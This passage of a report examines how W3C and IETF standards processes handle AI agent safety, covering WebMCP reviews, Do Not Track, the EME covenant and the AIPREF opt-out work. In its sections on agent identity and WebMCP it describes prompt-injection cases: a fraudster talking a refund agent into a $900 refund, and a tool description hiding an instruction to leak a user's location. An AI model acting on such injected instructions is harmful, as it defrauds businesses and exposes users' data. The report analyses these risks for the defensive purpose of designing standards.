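A W3C Community Group needs only five supporters to launch. In May 2026, Amir Hameed Mir proposed one called AI Safety Governance & Interoperability. According to W3C's *Proposed Group*, it would explore ways for AI systems to publish, discover and negotiate safety constraints, along with verifiable information about how a model produced its output. For example, a pharmacy's website might publish a rule that a person must confirm every order, and a visiting AI agent could respond that it can comply.

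Under the proposal, the group would not write governance policies, standards for training or aligning models, identity systems, or "certification, auditing, or compliance frameworks". It could have given the pharmacy a way to state its rule, but another group would have had to write a framework for checking whether agents obeyed it. AUDIT's charter also excludes compliance frameworks, but it covers the records an auditor would need. Mir gave no reason for the exclusions, which may have been meant to avoid policy disputes and overlap with other groups.

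The group hadn't launched by late August, most likely because it failed to attract five supporters. It was not among the new groups W3C announced in May or the 188 open groups listed in W3C's *Community Groups* on 26 August.

Other groups with similar concerns found supporters quickly. According to W3C, the Online Safety Community Group had six supporters and launched on 30 April, the day Tara Whalen proposed it. In February, W3C launched a group on disclosing AI-written content one day after David Weekly proposed it. Mir was one of its five supporters. These cases suggest that safety is an acceptable subject for a Community Group and that it helps to recruit supporters before proposing a group.

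Most of W3C's new agent groups are mainly concerned with safety. Eight groups on the August list had names beginning with "Agent", "Agentic" or "AI Agent". Judging by their descriptions, five mainly aim to identify agents, limit what they do or record their behaviour. Two focus on communication and memory, and one on resolving disputes between agents. By contrast, only 14 per cent of the distinct works in the July count of IETF agent drafts were safety-oriented.

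Counting groups exaggerates support for this work, because five people can start one. W3C's *Community & Business Groups* lists 238 participants in June for the AI Agent Protocol group, which develops ways for agents to find each other and work together. The Web Machine Learning group, which works on WebMCP among other things, had 273. The Agentic Integrity Verification Specification group, which wants tamper-evident records of what agents do, had 11. It had launched only in April, so the gap may have narrowed since.

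People can also attach safety work to a larger group's project. The chairs of the AI Agent Protocol group invited people to form the Agent Trust Protocol group, which W3C announced on 4 June. Its job is to write the security and privacy modules that the larger group had described but left for others to contribute. The new group starts with a clear role and a potential audience of more than 200 people. But developers may start using the communication protocol before the modules are ready.

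### What existing groups leave out

Suppose a fraudster persuades the retailer's refund agent that a laptop never arrived, and the agent refunds $900. The retailer loses the money even though every check succeeds. The agent's credential is valid, the manager gave it permission to issue refunds, attestation shows that nobody has altered its software, and the log is complete.

The agent's judgement is at fault, and none of these mechanisms checks it. The manager wanted the agent to refund customers with genuine complaints, but a token can only express something like "may issue refunds up to $1,000". Kasselman and colleagues explicitly leave out the step of turning an agent's task, usually described in ordinary language, into a list of permissions. Keeping credentials away from the language model prevents a fraudster from stealing them, but the fraudster can still persuade the model to use them.

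Another weakness is that under AIMS, which requires companies to keep logs, a company could hold all the records of its own agent's mistakes. Nelson objects that regulators would then depend on logs "controlled by the party whose conduct is under scrutiny". AUDIT's supporters want someone independent of the agent to run the auditing service. A group that exists to identify software has less reason to require that independence.

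An existing group's success could also make it harder to start a new one. Critics raised AUDIT's overlap with WIMSE and OAuth in May, before WIMSE adopted AIMS. Anyone who opposes a separate auditing group can now cite a WIMSE document that requires logs, even though it doesn't require those logs to connect a user's original request to the actions of the last agent in the chain.

The best reply is that stronger protections cannot work without identity and logs. *Assembly Required*, published by IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, explains that each layer of AIMS relies on guarantees from the layer below. It compares an agent without properly bound credentials to "a privileged insider with no audit trail". After the laptop fraud, a retailer with AIMS could trace the agent's other refunds, see who had approved its access and withdraw that access. Without reliable identities,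 the retailer might not know which agent to stop. A regulator that ordered a faulty agent suspended would face the same problem.

This reply is convincing for protections that depend on finding a particular agent or person, such as revoking access or establishing liability, but less so for protections that apply to everyone. Without waiting for WIMSE to finish its work, the payment service could hold every refund above $500 for a person to check, whoever requested it, and the retailer could test how often the agent falls for false stories before letting it handle real money.

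The reply also depends on someone building the stronger layers. In the July version of the AIMS draft, the authorisation section takes up about seven pages, while the policy and compliance sections together fill less than one. WIMSE now controls the text, so supporters of stronger safeguards can propose specific requirements for those two sections before the group publishes the draft.

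## Required security, privacy and human rights reviews

The IETF requires every RFC to include a section on security, so the WIMSE group's draft on agents will need one. Such a rule appeals to safety advocates because they have to win the argument only once, and the rule then applies to every later group. The risk is that authors add a paragraph without changing the design.

### The IETF's security section

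*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explained how to write the security considerations section that the IETF already required. It described earlier sections as "relatively weak". Many authors had written only that their memo did not discuss security issues.

The RFC 3552 guidelines assume an attacker who can read, change, delete or insert any message on the network. Authors have to explain which attacks they left out of scope and why, which the protocol prevents, and which still work. They must consider at least eavesdropping, tampering, man-in-the-middle attacks and replay, and identify ways to overload the system.

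In a protocol that carries an agent's refund requests, replay would mean copying a valid request and sending it again to collect the money twice. The authors could prevent this by numbering each request and having the payment service accept each number only once, or they could disclose that the protocol allows replay. Either would meet the guidelines, which require authors to disclose weaknesses but not to remove them all.

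RFC 3552 also generally assumes that nobody has compromised the computers at either end of a connection. This assumption fits AI agents poorly. A fraudster can persuade an AI agent that handles refunds that a laptop never arrived, without attacking the network. Authors could therefore write a thorough security considerations section for an agent protocol without mentioning this fraud.

Volunteers from the IETF's security directorate, which advises the security area directors, read drafts before the steering group votes on them. The volunteers can only comment, but an area director who agrees with a comment can turn it into a "Discuss" and hold the document back. The director is expected to explain what would resolve the problem, and the other directors can override a persistent hold through an alternative ballot. RFC 3552 also went through the steering group's evaluation. According to the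 IETF's log, area director Bill Fenner wrote on 12 February 2003 that the latest revision "resolves my concerns", and the document moved to approval the next day.

A required section can still become routine. For documents about managing network equipment, the IETF offers standard security text warning that certain settings "may be considered sensitive or vulnerable in some network environments". This helps authors remember a known risk, but they can paste it in without examining their own design. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Nir and Westerlund, 2016) proposed a revision of the 2003 guidance, but the individual draft expired the following February.

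### How surveillance became an attack

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic. Participants at the IETF's November meeting in Vancouver showed strong support for responding by humming, the IETF's informal way of gauging agreement. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote the resulting policy, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which the IETF published as RFC 7258 in May 2014.

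The policy covers widespread, often covert collection of what people send or of information about their communications, such as who contacted whom. It treats this as an attack whatever the motive, because a protocol can't let in well-meaning observers while keeping out criminals who use the same techniques. Working groups therefore don't have to judge whether a particular government or company is behaving badly.

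RFC 7258 requires a working group to be able to explain how it considered monitoring and, if the issue is relevant, to justify its design. It doesn't require a new section in the document. A reviewer can ask for this explanation on any draft, and an area director can hold the document if the answer is poor. Under the policy, groups should reduce monitoring where possible without making networks unmanageable.

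Later protocols included substantive security and privacy changes. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, encrypts the certificate that identifies a website's server, which earlier versions sent unencrypted. It also drops an older key-exchange method that let anyone who later obtained the server's private key decrypt recorded traffic. QUIC, which the IETF published in 2021 as a faster way to carry web traffic, encrypts most of the control information that the older TCP exposes. Two other standards encrypt the lookups that turn a website's name into an address.

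RFC 7258 only partly explains the design of TLS 1.3 and QUIC. The designers of TLS 1.3 also wanted faster connections and protection from attacks on earlier versions, and Google had started work on QUIC before the Snowden disclosures. Even after the policy was adopted, the group that wrote HTTP/2, a new version of the web's basic protocol, couldn't agree to require encryption and published it in 2015 without that requirement.

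The new policy also conflicted with a kind of audit in TLS 1.3. Banks and other companies had used the older key method to inspect traffic inside their own data centres for fraud and faults. The TLS group didn't adopt their proposals for a way to keep doing so, but ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of TLS 1.3 for them in 2018. Anyone who wants to monitor AI agents by reading their traffic would face the same objection. AUDIT avoids it by having participants keep records themselves.

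### Privacy and human rights guidance

The IETF has treated privacy less strictly than security. Alissa Cooper and colleagues published *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* as RFC 6973 in July 2013, having written most of it before the disclosures. It gives authors questions to consider, such as which identifiers a protocol exposes, how long they last, and whether an observer could use them to link a person's activities. All of these questions apply to AUDIT's trace identifier. Under RFC 6973, whether a separate privacy section is worthwhile depends on the content of each document.

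Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath tried to do the same for human rights in *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280, 2017). Both had worked for ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression. They analysed the language of RFCs, interviewed IETF leaders and authors, and observed working groups, then translated rights into technical properties. Freedom of expression, for example, depends partly on resistance to censorship, so they suggested asking whether users can tell when someone has restricted their access to a resource.

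They did this work in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister body, which does research and doesn't set standards. In 2024, Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever published RFC 9620, which updates the questions and includes suggestions for interviewing experts and people whom a protocol affects. Protocol authors don't have to use either document.

Cath spent several years attending IETF meetings and interviewing participants to study how rights advocates fared there. The research, published as a 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis and a 2023 report, *Loud Men Talking Loudly*, describes an organisation that is formally open but hard for advocates to influence. Many engineers were reluctant to see their work as political, or thought that those who deployed a protocol were responsible for any harm. Abrasive arguments also wore newcomers down. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026)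 likewise cites criticism that "confrontational working practices" shut out non-profit organisations.

In *Wired Norms* (2020), another doctoral thesis, ten Oever studied several internet governance bodies through interviews, observation, and analysis of documents and mailing lists. Ten Oever argues that participants resist social norms that don't serve the goal of connecting networks. This could explain why encryption did better than human rights guidance, since engineers already saw protecting a connection from attackers as their job.

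Cath and ten Oever had both taken part in the campaign they studied, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in how people judged the campaign. Their methods are good for explaining why engineers resisted, but less good for measuring how many protocols changed. Comparing drafts before and after a human rights review would measure that better.

### How W3C review works

W3C asks its groups to seek review from specialists in accessibility, internationalisation, privacy and security, and from its Technical Architecture Group (TAG). A group first answers a questionnaire on security and privacy, including whether a feature exposes information about the user's underlying platform to websites and whether it gives access to a device's sensors. The group then requests reviews, and the reviewers file their concerns publicly alongside the specification.

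A working group must show how it handled these concerns before its specification can become a Candidate Recommendation. A reviewer who remains unsatisfied can file a Formal Objection, which a Council decides. Reviewers can therefore delay a specification but can't veto it alone. Community Groups don't have to seek these reviews.

Reviewers are also in short supply. An agenda for the W3C Privacy Working Group listed a review of another specification that still needed a second reviewer. Reviewers' priorities can conflict, too. Participants at an August meeting of the accessibility group noted that W3C groups had passed over some potentially useful features for fear of privacy risks (W3C, 2026).

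### WebMCP

WebMCP is a test of how this review system handles AI agents. An agent visiting an online shop normally has to work out from the page which button does what. With WebMCP, the page can offer "tools" that the agent calls directly, such as one for searching products and another for starting a checkout. Each tool has a description in ordinary language and a list of the information it needs. WebMCP covers only how pages register tools and, despite its name, is otherwise unrelated to MCP. Google and Microsoft lead the work in W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, which took it on in September 2025 (Kostiainen, 2025).

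The group discussed the risks early. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, pointed out that an agent can inherit a user's identity from the browser, have access to their browsing history and payment details, and carry information between sites. A malicious weather tool's description could contain a hidden instruction telling the agent to reveal the user's location. Huang also warned of tools that request too much personal data or misrepresent what they do, such as a tool called "view basket" that might place an order.

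The specification was slower to cover these risks. In February 2026, Tom Jones complained on a W3C list that the security section of WebMCP's explanatory document contained only a general acknowledgement and a request for help. Johann Hofmann of Google replied that the group would be happy to discuss the threats (Hofmann, 2026). Di Maio found that the security section of the 27 February draft had only a note linking to a separate document and the accessibility section was blank.

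On 14 May the group decided to seek early reviews, although it wasn't required to. It still had no formal threat model, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). Google had begun preparing a public trial in Chrome.

The group's answers to the questionnaire show how a checklist can miss what is new about agents. According to W3C's June minutes, when members discussed whether WebMCP gives websites access to sensors, Hofmann was happy to answer "no" and explain that browsers can already expose such information. That answer was reasonable for the interface alone, but the questionnaire examines one feature at a time, and Huang was worried about what an agent might do by combining features, sites and personal data.

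#### Objections and responses

In June, the team behind Apple's Safari browser opposed WebMCP. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes Mike Wyrzykowski's argument that if agents find a page hard to use, the page's own structure has a gap. Fixing that structure would also help people who use screen readers. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* (hidde.blog) reports that the Safari team cited the specification's own statement that there was "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". A security section can thus be useful even when it fixes nothing, because it gives critics a documented weakness that supporters can't easily dispute.

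W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of its review, shows a deeper disagreement. At a meeting in early August, Dominic Farolino of Google argued that most of the security concerns apply to any agent that uses the web. An agent can already type a user's social security number into a pizza site's ordinary form. Farolino said that no web interface can prevent this, so the solution has to come from another layer, such as the agent itself. Sarah Drasner, also of Google, added that agents were already reading pages and that WebMCP would improve on current practice.

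Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, replied that building WebMCP into the web would introduce agents into the platform itself, and that W3C would have made matters worse if the risks remained unresolved. Lola Odelola, another member, said that users' safety came before the interests of website authors and that W3C shouldn't standardise a practice merely because it exists.

Farolino is right that WebMCP didn't create prompt injection, but the makers of any other component could say the same about theirs. Chrome for Developers (2026) tells agent makers to guard against hidden instructions in tool descriptions and in content such as user comments, which leaves much of the protection to each agent. A shopper can't tell from the page how well their agent guards against these instructions.

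The group did change parts of the design, although formal reviewers weren't responsible for most of the changes.

| Concern | Response by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded pages could offer malicious tools | The group chose a model that identifies each tool's source, and Chrome's trial limits which pages can use WebMCP |
| Agents could take actions that users can't undo | The group agreed in May to study possible warning labels |
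| A tool may need the user's input partway through | The group agreed to specify one form of interaction first and kept discussing two others |
| Descriptions or outputs could contain hidden instructions | The group documented the risk, and Chrome issued advice to agent makers |
| Agents could use functions that people can't see | The TAG and the group still disagreed |

Most of the design changes came from the group's own engineers. They chose the model for embedded pages, for example, before requesting formal reviews on 25 June. The reviews led W3C's security specialists to start a threat model, which W3C recorded as a draft in August. In September, Odelola pointed the TAG to an issue from Nick Doty, a privacy reviewer, about security and privacy risks for which the group had provided no mitigations.

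The dispute over hidden functions is partly about how developers should define a tool. They can add labels to an existing HTML form, which people can also see and use, or write a separate function in JavaScript. Some TAG members wanted the group to finish the form-based version first. Farolino replied that many tasks don't fit into forms and that developers in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times, compared with about 20,000 times for form-based ones. These figures show heavy use of the JavaScript version, but a few busy sites could account for much of it. They are also weak evidence of whether that version is better for people who use screen readers.

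#### Status in late 2026

On 26 October, the TAG published an interim comment and postponed its final review. It saw value in WebMCP but feared a "web for agents" with functions that people couldn't reach. It also raised problems with languages, model reliability and the name. The TAG said members' concerns should be addressed before WebMCP ships, though it hadn't agreed on how much each one mattered.

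The TAG planned to cover the security, privacy and delegation risks common to all browsing agents in a separate document. That document may give better advice than a review of one interface could, but the separation also makes it easier for WebMCP's designers to treat the hardest risks as other people's responsibility, as DAWN and agentproto did when they left accountability to other groups.

WebMCP was still a Community Group draft, and the group wanted to move it to a working group, where reviews would carry more weight. Chrome's documentation still listed it as a trial on 16 October (Klepper and Beaufort, *Imperative API*, 2026). Google planned to run the trial through Chrome 156 and estimated that it would ship WebMCP in Chrome 157 (Chromium, *Intent to Experiment*, 2026), and the TAG can't stop it from doing so.

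### When review changes a design

Reviewers have more influence when they can propose a fix. After 2013, the IETF's working groups could encrypt more of their protocols because the techniques already existed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that many security problems with AI agents have no robust technical solution yet. A reviewer who raises prompt injection can ask for limits on what tools may do, but can't ask the group to eliminate the problem, and often has to choose between issuing a warning and refusing approval.

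The same W3C group produced both kinds of result in its other work. The Prompt API lets websites use an AI model in the browser. After the TAG objected to settings that depended on a particular model, the group began testing a few named modes instead. Mozilla was concerned that passing fragments of web pages to the Translator API, which translates text in the browser, could let an attacker inject code. In August the group resolved to describe that attack in the security section. In this case, that may have been enough, because the group hadn't decided to support such fragments and could leave developers to handle them safely.

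Reviewers also have more influence if they can withhold something the designers need. In October, Farolino said the WebMCP team was working with Mozilla to make "the necessary API changes to gain their support". A feature that works in only some browsers is less useful to websites, so Mozilla's support is worth changing the API for. The TAG can offer only its opinion. Its members recalled a group that received the verdict "satisfied with concerns", noticed the word "satisfied" and ignored the concerns. In October they looked for a label that would be harder to misread.

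A veto is the strongest of these tools, but it applies to a document, not a product. Hadley Beeman, a TAG member, expected agents to gain this kind of access even if the TAG said they shouldn't. A privacy reviewer could also use a veto to block a safety proposal, such as an audit log. Required sections are weaker, but they create a public record of known risks and give an area director something specific to challenge. Optional advice is the easiest to publish and probably changes the least, unless someone in the group argues for it.

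RFC 7258, the IETF's policy on pervasive monitoring, is probably a better model for accountability than another mandatory section in RFCs. Under a similar policy, a reviewer could ask any group working on agents how a user harmed by an agent's action would find out who authorised it, and an area director could hold the document until the group had a good answer. Such a policy would need agreement across the IETF, which reached agreement on surveillance only after the Snowden disclosures.

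## Proposals that conflict with participants' business interests

After the Snowden disclosures, companies could encrypt web traffic without giving up much of what they sold. Other protections conflict more with their business interests. Participants at the W3C proposed letting users refuse tracking, which reduces advertisers' revenue, and having companies such as film studios promise not to sue security researchers, which limits those companies' legal options. Participants at the IETF proposed letting publishers opt out of AI training, which leaves AI companies with less data.

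### Do Not Track

Do Not Track let people tell websites that they didn't want companies to track them across the web. When a user ticked a box in the browser's settings, the browser added a header, `DNT: 1`, to every request, including those to advertising companies. The signal didn't block anything, so it protected users only if companies chose to comply.

Browser makers added the Do Not Track signal quickly. Mozilla added it to Firefox, followed by Microsoft to Internet Explorer in March 2011, Apple to Safari that April and Google to Chrome in November 2012, according to LWN. In September 2011 the W3C formed the Tracking Protection Working Group, which worked on two documents. One defined the signal, which cost browser makers almost nothing to send. The other set out what a company should do on receiving it, and advertising companies stood to lose money by complying.

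#### What "tracking" meant

Suppose someone reads about running shoes on a news site. An advertising network records the visit and shows them shoe adverts on a weather site the next day. Privacy advocates wanted networks to stop recording such visits. The advertising industry offered to stop using these records to choose adverts, but wanted to keep collecting data for other purposes, such as market research. Under the industry's proposal, users who opted out would have seen fewer targeted adverts but stayed in the same databases.

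The ad industry and privacy representatives could not agree in two years of talks on how websites should interpret the Do Not Track signal, and several privacy representatives gave up, according to Softpedia's *Do Not Track Is Dead as Ad Industry Group Quits Talk*. In September 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the industry, left too. W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", but Peter Swire, who had just stepped down as the group's co-chair, was among those who doubted the effort (Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*).

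The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and using it outside the context it came from. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) set out the practices a company could claim to follow, with exceptions for purposes such as security and limiting how often a person saw the same advert. By the end of 2014, four of the document's five editors had stopped working on it.

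#### The fight over defaults

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that they could not tell from an automatic signal what the user wanted. That September Roy Fielding, an Adobe employee who edited the Do Not Track specification, changed the Apache web server software to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. The Digital Advertising Alliance told its members they needn't honour it either. Microsoft abandoned the default in 2015.

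The advertisers had a point, because the group had designed the signal to express a deliberate choice. But companies tracked people who had never chosen to be tracked, and with the signal off by default, they would have kept tracking anyone who left the settings alone. Most people don't change their settings, so the default largely determined how much the standard would cost the industry.

#### Why the group closed

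By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), and its specification had been a Candidate Recommendation since August 2015. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, named Twitter, Pinterest and Medium among the few companies whose websites honoured the signal voluntarily. Other companies had long said its meaning was unclear. IAPP thought progress on the standard weakened this excuse, but still didn't expect many more companies to comply soon.

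The last charter of W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group gave it a tenth of one staff member's time (*Tracking Protection Working Group Charter*, 2016). The group closed in January 2019, and W3C published its specification as a Note, which is not a standard. W3C's reason, given in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, was that too few companies had deployed the specification or planned to.

Apple removed the Do Not Track signal from Safari the following month. A website can recognise a user by combining enough small details about their browser, and the Do Not Track setting had become one of those details, according to University of Oxford (2020) researchers. They also caution against blaming only the advertising industry, because many news sites depend on advertising and a complete ban on tracking would devastate them.

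### Global Privacy Control

In 2020 a group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched Global Privacy Control, a partial successor to Do Not Track. It works in almost the same way, with the browser adding the header `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests. The main difference is legal. Since 2014 California had required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but had allowed them to ignore it. Under regulations that took effect in 2020, businesses covered by the state's privacy act must treat a signal like Global Privacy Control as a valid request not to sell the user's data.

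W3C's Privacy Working Group took on the specification for Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share a user's data, only after regulators had begun to enforce it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado and several other states have since required businesses to honour such signals, and a California law passed in 2025 requires browser makers to offer one from January 2027.

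The law also settled the two disputes that had held up Do Not Track. California's statute defines selling and sharing data, so engineers and advertisers didn't have to agree on definitions. On defaults, the state accepted that someone who picks a browser designed for privacy has already made a choice.

Global Privacy Control, however, restricts companies less than Do Not Track would have. A shop that receives the signal can still record everything a customer does on its own site, and a company outside the reach of these laws can ignore it. This may partly explain its success. But Do Not Track's supporters had also accepted exceptions, and most companies still ignored their signal.

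### The Encrypted Media Extensions covenant

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a browser play films that a studio has encrypted to prevent copying. The browser passes the film to a separate decryption component, so a viewer can watch Netflix without installing a plug-in. EME itself is a capability-focused standard, and the safety proposal was a legal promise that critics wanted companies to make in return for the standard.

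They worried that US copyright law generally forbids bypassing such copy protection, even when nobody makes an illegal copy. Suppose a researcher suspects that the decryption component leaks a record of what people watch. The researcher might have to bypass the protection to prove it, and the component's maker could then sue. The law has exemptions for security research, but critics considered them too narrow to rely on.

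The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation and W3C member, proposed a covenant. Companies working on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) would promise not to use anti-circumvention laws against people who bypassed the copy protection for legitimate reasons, such as finding security flaws or adapting films for disabled viewers. The companies could still sue anyone who pirated a film.

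W3C already asked members for a similar sacrifice in its patent policy, under which companies that work on a standard promise not to charge others for using their patents on it. Most technology companies gain from that policy because each might otherwise owe the others money, but the companies that relied on copy protection would have gained little from the covenant. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017), a critical account, describes the film industry's trade association as demanding copy protection in the web's standards, with strong backing from Netflix.

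#### The votes

The working group carried on without the covenant. Cory Doctorow, who represented EFF, accused its chair of vetoing the work, which W3C disputed. According to EFF, when members voted on EME in early 2017, the German National Library, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People, the browser maker Brave and dozens of others opposed publishing it without protections. The vote totals were confidential. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, then suggested a much narrower covenant that would protect only researchers who revealed leaks of private data, but W3C did not adopt that one either.

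Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director at the time, could overrule objections, which a Council now decides. On 6 July 2017 he approved EME, reasoning that it was better for users' security, privacy and accessibility than the alternatives outside the web (InfoQ, 2017). EFF appealed and argued that he should not have overruled so many members when W3C had never asked its membership about a covenant (EFF, 2017).

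In the appeal vote, 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard on 18 September (W3C, 2017), and EFF resigned the same day. W3C's chief executive called the dispute "one of the most divisive debates in the history of the W3C community" (Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*).

The vote is poor evidence of what members thought of the covenant, because they were voting on whether to publish EME. Some of the 108 who voted to publish may have liked the covenant but wanted the standard more. By then browsers already supported EME and film services were using it, so W3C could have withheld only its endorsement. The covenant's supporters would have had more influence years earlier, before W3C agreed to work on EME.

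### AI Preferences

In September 2024, the Internet Architecture Board held the AI-CONTROL workshop to explore how publishers could opt out of AI uses of their content. Nottingham and Krishnan (2025) explain in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* that most publishers had never imagined that companies would train AI models on their pages. The IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) in January 2025, with Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan as chairs. The final workshop report appeared as RFC 9969 in May 2026.

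The charter asks for a vocabulary of preferences and for standard ways to attach them to content (IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*). Suppose a recipe site wants to appear in search results but doesn't want AI companies to train on its recipes. Under the August 2026 version by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, it would work like this:

1. The publisher writes its preferences as `train-ai=n, search=y`.
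2. The publisher puts them in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit, or in a header that the site sends with each page.
3. A crawler that understands the vocabulary marks training as disallowed and search as allowed. Any use the publisher didn't mention is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on how a company should treat it.
4. If two statements about the same content conflict, the refusal normally wins. A photographer's refusal could therefore override a website's permission.
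5. The AI company decides whether to comply.

Keller and Thomson deliberately leave enforcement to law, contracts or other technology, and warn that preferences "are not a security mechanism". The publisher would also struggle to detect a violation. It can see from its site's records that a crawler visited a forbidden page, but not what a company did with a page it was allowed to fetch. Confirming who runs the crawler is a job for the separate Web Bot Auth group.

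#### The contested terms

Participants have argued about three kinds of use. For training, they disagree over which AI models count. In a poll at the group's April 2026 meeting, participants strongly preferred a broad definition covering AI models in general. Some worried that under a narrower definition, a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text (IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026)). Yet the August draft covered only models "used to generate synthetic content". If a company switched a model's purpose, that wording would apply only after the training was finished. According to the draft, its definitions do not have consensus.

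Search was difficult because search engines now use AI throughout, including to rank pages. Nottingham told a meeting in March that a publisher that refused all AI might vanish from the results, and that some participants saw this as an imbalance of power (IETF (2026)). The August draft therefore lets a search engine train models on a page if it uses them only for search. Results must link to the page and may show excerpts to help users judge its relevance, but AI-written summaries don't count as search.

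The hardest category covers AI systems that fetch pages to answer a user's question. In April some participants argued that these answers were taking visitors from small publishers and garbling their work into "Frankenstein recipes". Another replied that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The group proposed an "AI output" category in October 2025, but it was absent from the December draft. A category for AI answers was back by October 2026, according to AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026).

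The group also argued about who could ignore a preference. The version by Keller and Thomson (2025) listed examples such as making captions for disabled people, preserving websites and detecting harmful uploads. One participant wanted to keep such a list to reassure cautious universities and libraries. Another objected that setting policy on internet access exceeded the group's charter. The August 2026 draft left out the list.

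#### The missed dates

The group was due to finish in August 2025. That month, *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus. The update came from Open Future, a non-profit whose Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary. But during the last call in September, several participants raised fundamental objections. One was that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a preference against "AI" was like a preference against a programming language (IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025)). In November, a summary of the group's meeting described the group as "back to square one" (IETF).

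The group moved its deadlines to August 2026 and missed them too. By July its draft on attaching preferences had expired (IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*). With no finished standard available, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched its own vocabulary in September 2025, and a group backed mainly by US publishers and content delivery networks later released another (Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*). Publishers now had several incompatible ways to state the same preference.

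#### The companies' own opt-out

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed adding a named group to robots.txt. A site that refuses training for everything except its press kit would write:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kevin Kelley, who works for Anthropic, posted the proposal as an individual draft. Microsoft plans to honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google from early that year. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date, although Anthropic had begun building support (Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Meta made no commitment. Alissa Cooper, who co-wrote the IETF's privacy guidance, points out that the signal could become the usual method whatever the working group decides (Cooper (2026), in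 *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*).

Site owners would no longer need separate rules for a growing list of AI companies' crawlers. But the companies chose the easiest part of AIPREF's work. The draft uses the group's training category and has no equivalent for search, even though, as Cooper notes, two of its backers run almost the entire web search market. It also doesn't cover pages fetched to answer a question. In those cases, Google will treat a refusal as also covering Gemini's answers based on web pages, while Microsoft will offer a separate control.

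A site with no stated training preference has not opted out, and an existing rule for all crawlers, written with an asterisk, doesn't count as a preference (Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Alex Springer, of the publishers' standards coalition SPUR, objected to this default and said that backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Paul Bannister, of the media company Raptive, called the signal "window dressing" because the companies hadn't promised to stop buying data from outside scrapers, but he considered it one useful control among many (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

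The four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and 0.15 per cent of them (about 1.5 million) were for robots.txt, according to figures that Abu-Fadel reports. A crawler doesn't need to reread the file before every page, so we can't tell from this share whether the companies will comply.

### Is AIPREF a fair test for safety?

AIPREF is a good test of whether a standards body can get powerful companies to respect other people's instructions. A publisher that refuses to let AI companies train on its work is in much the same position as a customer who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight. Both depend on a company to pass on their instruction and follow it, and neither can easily check whether it did. If AI companies resist a simple yes-or-no signal about training, they may resist detailed records of their agents' decisions even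 more.

AIPREF is a weaker guide to safety proposals in general. Publishers complain mostly of lost income and lost control over their work, and leaving a recipe out of the training data doesn't make a model less likely to delete a customer's files. An AI company also gains little directly from an opt-out, while it might gain from a standard that prevents expensive accidents. For that reason, a safety proposal would probably meet less resistance than AIPREF has.

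In other ways AIPREF has had advantages that most safety proposals lack. Large publishers support it, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to honour machine-readable preferences, as Cooper explains. AUDIT, the proposal to record what agents do, has no similar group of companies whose income depends on it.

Some opponents of AIPREF are not protecting a business interest. EFF, which fought for the covenant at W3C, opposes some of the proposals for controlling automated access to content. Its post *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) argues that journalists, researchers and archives also need automated access to websites. According to Techdirt's version of the post, EFF and its allies have "successfully resisted" some of the proposals EFF considers most dangerous. Digital Medusa's *Missing Notes on AI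 Training Standards and Policy* adds that the debate gives far more attention to what publishers want than to what people who use AI want. Part of AIPREF's delay therefore comes from disagreement about the public interest.

### How proposals stall

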